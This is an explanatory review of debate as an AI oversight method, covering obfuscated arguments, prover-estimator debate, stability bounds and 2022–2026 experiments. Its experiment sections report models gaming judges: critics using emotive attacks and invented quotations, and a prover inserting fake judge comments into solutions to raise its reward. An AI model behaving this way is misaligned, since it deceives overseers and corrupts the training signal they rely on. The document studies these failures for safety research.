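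Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*. If no judgment's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments the protocol needs grows with *K*². A conjunctive argument with 1,000 steps, each almost certain to pass, has a *K* close to 1,000, so *K*² is about a million, and having people judge every step would take fewer judgments. Even when *K* is 1, the published version takes roughly 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one disputed step, though this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

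The larger restriction is that someone must be able to write the argument down. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of her code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### When the explanation is too long to write

A 2024 follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why this restriction matters. Many computer scientists believe that a standard computer can run any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If so, people could follow whatever an AI system can work out, using only polynomially more steps, but that could still be far too many. For example, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and the explanation a person could check may be about as long as the data.

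The post describes this gap with two oracles, which in complexity theory are black boxes that answer a question in a single step. One gives human judgments and the other gives the AI system's own quick judgments. A program can replace any answer from the AI oracle with a long series of steps that people can judge.

Suppose Alice needs 1,000 steps to reach an answer, and each takes a million human-checkable steps to justify. The full explanation has a billion steps. Alice and Bob could try to avoid writing it out:

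1. Alice writes down her 1,000 steps.
2. Bob disputes one of them.
3. Alice expands that step into a million smaller ones.
4. Bob disputes one of those, and the judge checks it.

They would write only 1,001,000 steps. But this works only if Bob knows which of the 1,000 steps to dispute. Alice may have filled her list with questions that neither debater can answer, and given a false answer to exactly one. Bob would then have to expand every step, which brings the total back to a billion.

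The post proposes that Bob expose Alice by asking her a question to which he has planted the answer. Suppose Alice claims that a large number has no prime factors in any of several ranges. Bob multiplies two large primes that only he knows and asks a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the product lie. If she fails, he can continue the debate on his planted question and win. If she answers correctly, he has to return to her original argument.

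This works only if Bob can create such questions and Alice can't tell them from real ones, and neither is guaranteed. Bitcoin miners, for example, solve puzzles by searching for an input that a scrambling function turns into an output of a required form. If Bob could choose the output, he could scramble an input of his own and ask Alice to recover it. But when the puzzle fixes the required output, he can't plant an answer without solving a puzzle himself.

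One reader asked why Alice wouldn't just answer "I don't know" to the planted question. According to the reply, that answer would count against her only if the two questions were equally hard, and nobody on the project knew how to state this condition usefully, but a different protocol with better properties was coming soon.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

That was presumably prover-estimator debate, which appeared in June 2025. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate in which Bob no longer has to find Alice's mistake. He only has to say how likely each of her subclaims is to be true, and it is Alice who has to find a mistake in his estimates:

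1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. His estimate for one may depend on whether others are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She may also say that it is about right, but then she earns nothing for it.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process.
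5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In each round before the last, Alice can also earn a reward if Bob's new probabilities don't fit the one he gave in the previous round, for example if he gave a claim a 20% chance of being true and then gives its parts probabilities that imply 70%. She earns it only if she has correctly said whether his earlier estimate was too high or too low, and she is penalized if she got the direction wrong. The rewards and penalties grow from round to round, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

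Suppose Alice makes a simple obfuscated argument. Her claim is false and depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the 2020 rules, Bob had to pick one subclaim and had a one in ten chance of being right. Under the new rules, he says that the claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true.

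Alice has to say that one of these probabilities is wrong. Suppose she picks a subclaim, says 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. Nine times in ten it is true, and she gains 0.1, the gap between 90% and certainty. One time in ten it is false, and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If she says 90% is too high, the gains and losses swap and still cancel out. She could gain only by knowing something about the subclaims that Bob's estimates leave out, and by assumption she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program with all its logic in one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the author probably can't either. Bob only has to express that kind of suspicion accurately.

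In harder cases, it is less obvious what probabilities Bob should give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good strategy exists by constructing one from Alice's strategy. They begin by treating every combination of answers to her subclaims as equally likely. Whenever Alice can profit from errors in these estimates, they adjust the estimates to prevent it. They show that after a limited number of adjustments, she can no longer exploit any errors.

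Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. It shows that Bob has a winning strategy not too much larger than Alice's, but training would still have to find that strategy, which researchers have since attempted. However, the bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only when Alice splits her claim into a few parts at a time.

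### Why honest arguments have to be stable

Bob can also use probabilities to attack a correct argument. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true, but Bob again says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance. He is completely wrong about her claim, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice says one of his estimates is too low, she gains 0.1. With 1,000 subclaims, he could give each a 99.9% chance, and she would gain only 0.001. The more subclaims a conjunctive argument has, the smaller Bob's penalty for falsely denying its conclusion.

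Bob can't do this when Alice's conclusion has more support than it needs. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. For the claim to be false, at least 17 of those 66 papers would have to be wrong. If Bob says the claim is certainly false, the probabilities he gives for each of the 66 papers being wrong must average at least 17/66, or about 26%. Alice can pick a paper he doubts at least that much and collect a substantial reward.

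Stability measures this difference. Suppose each subclaim has the opposite answer with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has the opposite answer with probability at most ρε, for every ε and however the errors are related. A low ρ therefore means a stable argument. A conjunction of ten true subclaims is 10-stable, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to fail. The claim about 66 papers is roughly 4-stable.

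The two halves of the guarantee rely on stability differently:

- Completeness requires it. An honest Alice can count on a reward only if Bob's errors about her subclaims are large whenever his error about her conclusion is large.
- Soundness doesn't. A dishonest Alice earns little because she can't tell Bob's estimates from the truth, and this is so whether or not her argument is stable.

If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she loses, so the judge may reject a correct answer but has no reason to accept a wrong one. The protocol is therefore safe to use when nobody knows whether the arguments are stable, though it may not be very useful.

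The reward also depends on ρ. If the most Alice can win in the last round is 1, then with *d* rounds of splitting she can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if she is honest and close to nothing if she lies. With three rounds, the minimum expected reward for honesty is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The smaller the difference between the expected rewards for honesty and lying, the more training debates it takes to distinguish them.

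The 2025 preprint's version of this theorem contained an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to other subclaims. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version that uses the overall probability of each subclaim. They credit the repair to Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had joined as authors.

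The corrected guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that Alice chooses her strategy before Bob finds his best reply. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a research agent trained by debate is safe. One of its three key assumptions is the absence of obfuscated arguments.

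### Barnes's objection

Commenting on the 2025 post, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem" for methods that split questions into parts. She found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change. The 2026 revision has the same title.

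Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, asked Barnes why. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, and thought most people who knew of the problem should find the new result significant. Barnes replied that she had always thought of it that way. The 2020 post had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. She had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wrote that the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post.

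Barnes is right about those examples. The honest physics trees were long and conjunctive, so an honest debater who used them under the new rules would earn almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that the 2020 post discussed the need for stability, and that they haven't shown that most questions have stable arguments.

Still, ignoring suspicious arguments was harder in 2020 than Barnes's reply suggests, because the judge couldn't tell which arguments to ignore and Bob had no reliable way to win against them. Under the new protocol, Bob has a reliable way to win that takes a bounded amount of computation, and Alice has a reason to look for a stable argument if there is one. The likely failure is now rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones.

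How much this limits debate depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes thought her honest debaters might have found more stable arguments by using independent evidence, but that exceptions were easy to find. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translated texts may translate well but have no compact argument that a particular translation is right. When another reader asked which claims lack stable arguments, she named any proof that needs every step to be correct.

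Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that a computer can check such proofs instead. Debaters could write their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Pfau suggested testing questions that fall in between, such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The judge can't see the textbook's proof but the debaters can, so the debaters have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like for such questions.

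Barnes described another possible approach, which doesn't require stable arguments. Some arguments follow the debaters' own understanding of a subject, so the debaters would quickly know which part was wrong if any part were. A protocol that could recognise these cases would let the judge accept some large, delicate arguments, but nobody has designed one.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He thought experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and said AISI wanted more human debates and datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

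Other readers questioned assumptions that the theorem shares with earlier work. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two are supposed to have the same knowledge, as copies of one model would, and that the result fails if Alice is much stronger. Another pointed out that if people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, Alice can choose subclaims of that kind. Irving called this a big issue and noted that people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes. That bias matters if developers use these methods to judge safety research done by AI systems.

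### Measuring how few errors would overturn a claim

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on her subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of them at random, using a formula, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim.

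The formula comes from fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues write as ρ because it equals the ρ in the definition of stability. A block is a set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, choosing the weights so that their total is as small as possible while the weights in every block add up to at least 1. That total is ρ. He then picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

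If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers must form one of these blocks. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer, even if he knows nothing about the subject.

If Alice says 66 of the 99 papers support her claim, at least 17 of those 66 have to be wrong to overturn it. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get 4 because they use exact fractions instead of whole papers. If Alice says only 50 papers support her claim, a single error overturns it, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. In a conjunction of *n* steps, every step needs a weight of 1, so ρ is *n*.

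Some subclaims may matter more than others. Suppose Alice's claim requires both that a certain dataset is genuine and that most of the 99 papers support the claim. She says that 66 do. An error about the dataset would overturn the claim by itself, so the dataset gets a weight of 1, while each of the 66 papers still gets 1/17. The weights add up to about 4.9, so Bob picks the dataset about one time in five and otherwise picks a paper.

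With several rounds, these chances multiply. If ρ is the same at every split and there are *d* rounds, Bob reaches a false leaf with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. The table applies this bound to a complete tree of depth three, with 99 subclaims at each split and 99³ = 970,299 leaves.

| What Alice claims at each split | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate |
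|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | about 4 | 1 in 4³ = 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 1 in 50³ = 125,000 |
| All 99 steps are correct | 1 | 99 | 1 in 99³ = 970,299 |

In the first row, repeating the debate 191 times gives Bob a 95% chance of catching a lie at least once. In the last row, he does no better than he would by picking leaves at random.

The developers set a limit on ρ in advance. With a limit of 4, Alice may argue from 66 papers but not from 50, even if exactly 50 support her claim. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on uncertain judgments and would change if any one of those judgments changed.

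Their protocol improves on prover-estimator debate by working for each individual question instead of on average, and by making honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. It also works when a question is split into many subclaims. For q = 99 subclaims, the factor 2³ᑫ in the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is about 10⁸⁹, while in the new protocol Bob's calculation for a simple majority takes one division.

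Like most of this theory, the protocol treats the judge's answer at each leaf as correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and repeating the debate gives them more chances to. If a judge wrongly rules against Alice on 1% of leaves, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates, so the developers would have to look at how often she loses rather than whether she ever loses. A lying Alice is guaranteed to meet a false leaf in only about 1.6% of debates, so they would need many more debates to tell her from an honest Alice who loses 1%.

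### What no protocol can do with a black box

Bob's part in this protocol is so mechanical that a short computer program could play it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that two rival AI systems are sometimes unnecessary when the arguments are stable. It used an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted system answers questions from a much weaker checker. Chen, Kalai and Xi wanted to avoid debate because it assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

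The method works if the final answer stays the same whenever a small fraction ε of the human judgments behind it are wrong. The checker can then sample some of those judgments. The version that requires the fewest human judgments needs a number proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many the whole computation uses.

Chen and colleagues also report a proof by other researchers that no single-system method can work for every computation that relies on a black box such as human judgment. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to check them all, so conjunctive arguments cause the same trouble even without a debate.

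Li and colleagues treat this condition as a special case of their own, in which every judgment has the same weight. For the claim that depends on a dataset and 99 papers, equal weights do not lower ρ, because one error in a hundred can overturn the claim. Bob's unequal weights lower ρ to 4.9. Chen and colleagues also require the whole computation to be laid out in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice split her claims during the debate.

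Li and colleagues then proved that, for a given argument tree, no other protocol can do much better than theirs. They consider a checker who combines the roles of Bob and the judge, can see the entire argument tree, and may question Alice in any way. Each leaf asks a different question, and the checker learns its answer only by asking for a human judgment. The proof runs as follows:

1. Start with a true claim whose splits all have a sensitivity of at least ρ.
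2. Suppose the checker looks at no more than *m* leaves.
3. There is always some set of leaves that would make the claim false if their answers were reversed, and that the checker has at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of looking at.
4. Reverse those answers. Unless the checker happens to look at one of them, everything looks the same as before and the verdict doesn't change.

To be right at least 90% of the time in both situations, the checker must examine at least 0.8 × ρᵈ leaves. That is 52 leaves for ρ = 4 and three rounds, and about 776,000 for the conjunctions in the last row of the table. The protocol by Li and colleagues matches this limit up to a constant factor.

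Doubly-efficient debate doesn't avoid this limit, because the limit counts Bob's own predictions of human judgment as well as the judge's verdicts. That protocol would need only one human judgment here, but Bob would still have to work through the whole tree to find the leaf to dispute.

The proof depends on treating human judgment as a black box, as all earlier theory of debate did. Some classical interactive proofs are much more powerful because the checker can use the inner workings of the computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. They leave open whether some other relaxation would help, or whether Bob could make better use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

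The black box also leaves out some of what a real debater knows. The proof puts the false leaves wherever the checker is least likely to look, but real mistakes may follow patterns. A debater who has seen many wrong arguments in a subject may have a good idea of where they usually fail. If so, he could beat the limit on those arguments without contradicting the theorem. Barnes's hope for arguments that follow the debaters' own understanding depends on this kind of knowledge.

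## Tests with people and language models since 2022

Only experiments can show whether debaters can sense where wrong arguments fail. Researchers have held many debates with people and language models since 2022. What each experiment adds depends partly on whether an obfuscated argument could have arisen in it and whether anyone checked for one.

### Debates about a hidden text

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The debaters could read the whole passage, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it.

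Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate for one or two turns and found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results with skilled debaters. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they hired half of New York University's debate team. Their judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate each other. Human judges who read these debates were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without any help.

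Anthropic's 2023 progress update described training debaters on the same kind of question, while a model acting as judge learned from their arguments.

These debates leave little room for an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice claims that a sailor in a story deserted because he feared his captain. If she is wrong, Bob can quote the passage that gives the real reason, and he has to search at most a few thousand words to find it. The judge is at a disadvantage only because she hasn't read the story, and one good quotation can make up for that.

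Debate helps less when the judge can read everything the debaters can. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks once the judge sees the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found smaller and more mixed gains.

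*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, lists obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem. It also warns that a weak model used in place of a human judge may reason too poorly to follow a debate, which would make its verdicts a noisy training signal.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an experiment in which obfuscation could not occur. In this improved version of the 2018 image experiment, a judge saw 4 of an image's 36 cells and had to say what the image showed. The debaters chose the cells, and in the main tests they computed the best choice exactly, so neither could miss a winning reply. When the judge did not learn during the experiment, a lone adviser's answers became 3.1% to 22.8% less accurate as the adviser got better at choosing cells. Debate's accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but it was never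 more than 2.9% higher than that of an adviser that picked cells at random. The opponent seems to have mainly kept the judge from being exploited, without adding the power expected from the complexity results.

### People as judges in 2025 and 2026

Later human studies used questions on which judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 with help from two AI debaters or from one AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

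*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = .028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value of 1.0 gives no reason to think this rise was more than chance.

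Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right, then gave them simple aids for checking its answers. The aids did not help overall, but in one of the two studies, seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong.

The accuracy figures don't show whether obfuscated arguments decided any of these verdicts. A wrong verdict counts as one error whether the honest side couldn't find the flaw in the opposing argument, explained it badly, or explained it well to a judge who didn't believe the explanation.

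### Training debaters on mathematics

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on competition mathematics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did the same in August, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In both experiments, one debater, Alice, proposes a solution, the other, Bob, criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Bob gains whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if it is correct.

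Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, for both debaters and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They compared two debate formats with two ways of training Alice alone, one that rewarded her when the judge accepted her solution and one that rewarded her when her answer was correct.

Alice became more accurate under all four training methods. With the weak judge, both debate formats did better than training on the judge's verdict alone and worse than training on the correct answers. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the four methods gave similar results, because that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly. Each curve came from a single training run, so the differences are only suggestive.

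While Alice's solutions improved, Bob's criticism became less honest. He learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by calling it incomplete or not a real proof. In the longer format, he would first agree that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in his last turn, when Alice could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected correct solutions.

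Alice probably kept improving because the training compares eight attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For example, a judge that accepted 10% of her correct solutions and 2% of her wrong ones would wrongly reject 90% of the correct ones, but its verdicts would still push her toward correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both debaters, Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. It gave eight verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

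| Who trains | What determines Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | The judge's verdict | 72.63% |
| Alice and Bob | The judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.74% |
| Alice alone | Whether her answer is correct | 77.30% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict and training on the correct answers. That is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak. When Alice trained alone on the judge's verdict, she learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. Such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, whereas with Bob in the game her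 accuracy stayed near its peak.

Debate worked this well only when Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques, to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote at great length and won almost every debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as he can regardless of the facts. They don't mind if he lies, as long as his attacks improve Alice's answers, because only her opening answer matters after training. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice. They worry that the limit may also stop him from explaining a subtle flaw.

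Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and keeping its answers under 50 words. Bob then made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate.

In another test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes revealed the instruction, as in one solution that included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training gradually overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about its usual level. This is some evidence on whether obfuscated arguments would emerge in training, because Alice began with an instruction to mislead and still found it easier to win by solving the problems. But the model could learn to solve many of these problems, so the result doesn't show what Alice would do if she couldn't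 find the right answer but could make a long, misleading argument.

An obfuscated argument was unlikely in either experiment. A solution to a competition problem is short enough for Bob to check every line. The judge also rules on the final answer, not the reasoning, so Bob can win by solving the problem himself without locating Alice's mistake. Alice can likewise win with faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Neither team set out to count mistakes that Bob couldn't find. When they read the transcripts, they mostly found judge hacking.

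### How obfuscation differs from judge hacking

Judge hacking and obfuscated arguments can both let the wrong side win a debate. In judge hacking, a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for long or confident answers, even though the truth is available. In an obfuscated argument, the judge may be right about every step she checks, but nobody can show her which step is wrong.

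| | Judge hacking | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Can the honest side locate the flaw? | Yes, or the argument has no flaw | No |
| What does the judge get wrong? | She believes a bad argument | She may get every step she checks right |
| Would a more careful judge help? | Yes | Only if she could find the flaw herself |
| What else might help? | Length limits, a right of reply | Stable arguments, or rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw |

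Much of Bob's judge hacking in the mathematics experiments worked against correct solutions, which had no flaw to find. The worry in the 2020 experiments was the opposite, that wrong answers would survive debate.

One result from Kenton and colleagues is harder to classify. They trained Bob on solutions Alice had already written, using the correct answers to decide his reward. He learned to assess the solutions accurately when rewarded for saying whether each was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. Bob could therefore recognize a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge, as an honest debater can when facing an obfuscated argument.

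Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent. But Bob may also have been unable to say where the solutions went wrong. They could test this by asking Bob to mark the first faulty line of each wrong solution and having a mathematician check the marked lines.

### Flaws that a critic can't demonstrate

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar case while testing a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The group then simulated training by selection, for example by keeping whichever of ten sampled critiques most reduced the judge's confidence in the solution.

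The main experiment covered 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic usually produced more accurate solutions than selecting for the judge's approval alone. Selecting the strongest critiques added almost nothing on average, although 28 questions may be too few to detect a small benefit.

Stronger critiques did help on some programming questions, because they gave the judge a specific case in which the program failed. One program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. A weak critique used the example of a tiny network in which the starting point has two neighbours, but wrongly gave the answer as 6, the same as the program's. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

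The right answer is 5, because the walk reaches one neighbour in one step and then takes another four, on average, to reach the other. So the program was wrong, but the judge didn't notice that the critique that exposed it was wrong too. The judge reached the right verdict for a bad reason, which would count as a success for debate in a measure of accuracy.

On another question, the program looked for the cheapest combination of two kinds of machine, using a shortcut that is reliable only if the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises. Rounding can make the cost go up and down several times. Even the strongest critique, which described this problem, gave only examples in which the shortcut still worked. Selecting stronger critiques made the results on this question worse.

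This comes close to obfuscation, but Bob knew which part of the program to suspect and lacked only an example to prove it. Arcadia Alignment had also turned off the model's ability to reason before writing, to save money, and the critic couldn't run code. A critic that could run the program on thousands of small inputs would have a good chance of finding one that fails.

Irving has said that weak obfuscated arguments are common, at least in the sense that examples are easy to construct. He called this an intuition, and Arcadia Alignment's experiment was not designed to test it.

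### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tested untrained models in a format where the critic may agree with the proposer, so neither model has to defend an answer it assesses as wrong. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extended the study to mathematics. The table shows the judge's score when the judge saw only the solution, when the proposer also defended the solution, and when a critic took part.

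| Subject | Debater and judge | Solution only | With a one-sided defence | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
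| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight cases as successes because debate beat the one-sided defence. In one of these, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. It beat the one-sided defence only because that defence made the judge worse. Debate clearly beat the solution alone in four cases.

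In the experiments, debate helped only when both the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Where debate helped with code and logic, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The proposer's and critic's later replies to each other made no measurable difference.

Even a judge that benefited relied heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B, judging debates by Qwen3.5-122B, had a recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge largely rubber-stamped the critic's opinion.

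Julian Michael, who had worked on the earlier human debates, commented that the format sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. Neither model gained anything by winning, so the format gave them no incentive to build obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledged that a safety case for debate needs an assumption about such arguments, which their experiment doesn't test.

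### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, a seemingly natural place to look for obfuscation, and found that the models learned almost nothing.

Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, both started as the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They debated QuALITY questions for up to 100 rounds of training, and larger models decided whether the final claims were true. Bob was updated after every round and Alice after every fifth round.

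Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a later run with a 3-billion-parameter model, his estimates stayed near 50%, even though he could see the passage. Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. In the original runs, her reward was mostly negative and her behaviour hardly changed. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better and took four days to train for 120 rounds.

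Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not match what models can learn from this kind of training, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. They list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely causes. If Alice's behaviour hardly changed, the experiment can't show how a capable model would respond to the incentives. Their abstract also mentions strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses, but an Alice who barely learned is poor evidence of such strategies.

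The experiment also gave Bob help he wouldn't have in practice, since he learned from a larger model's verdicts on the individual subclaims. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they did not build arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They recommend testing for it only after the models have learned to play the game.

### What a direct test would need

A limited search of work up to October 2026 found no experiment meant to produce obfuscated arguments or measure how often they occur. UK AISI lists the design of human debate studies as an open problem and cites the hard-to-find flaws in OpenAI's debates as an example of what such studies can uncover.

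A direct test would need expert debaters, independent experts to look for flaws, and a reliable record of where the flaws are. The record is the hardest to get, because the experimenters have to know where the flaws are even though neither debater can work it out.

Collections of known mistakes solve only part of this problem. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long solutions in which experts marked specific errors. Experimenters could use these to measure how well a debater finds mistakes. But the collection includes only errors that experts could find, so it leaves out the flaws that matter most here.

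Experimenters could instead plant the flaws. For a debate like the one about RSA-2048, they could multiply two large primes themselves, so they would know which of Alice's subclaims is false. This is easy to set up but artificial. A debate about a large computer program would be more realistic. The experimenters could use a thorough set of private tests to identify the faulty component and let the debaters argue from the code alone.

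The experiment could then run as follows:

1. An expert writes a long argument for a wrong answer, using Barnes and Christiano's recipe. Another writes an equally long argument for a right answer.
2. Other experts, as able as the writers, learn which answer is right and have a fixed time to look for the flaw in the wrong argument. At each split, they say which part they would dispute.
3. The experimenters compare these choices with the known location of the flaw and with random guessing.
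4. Judges who know little about the subject read both kinds of argument and try to tell them apart.
5. Experts debate the arguments in front of these judges.

The second step would measure how often an expert picks the right branch, which has not yet been measured. It would need a fair number of experts. If ten experts look for a flaw and none finds it, up to 26% of such experts might still be able to find it, at 95% confidence. With thirty experts, that limit falls to about 10%.

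To estimate how common the problem is, the experimenters would also have to include the kind of question that the OpenAI team left out.

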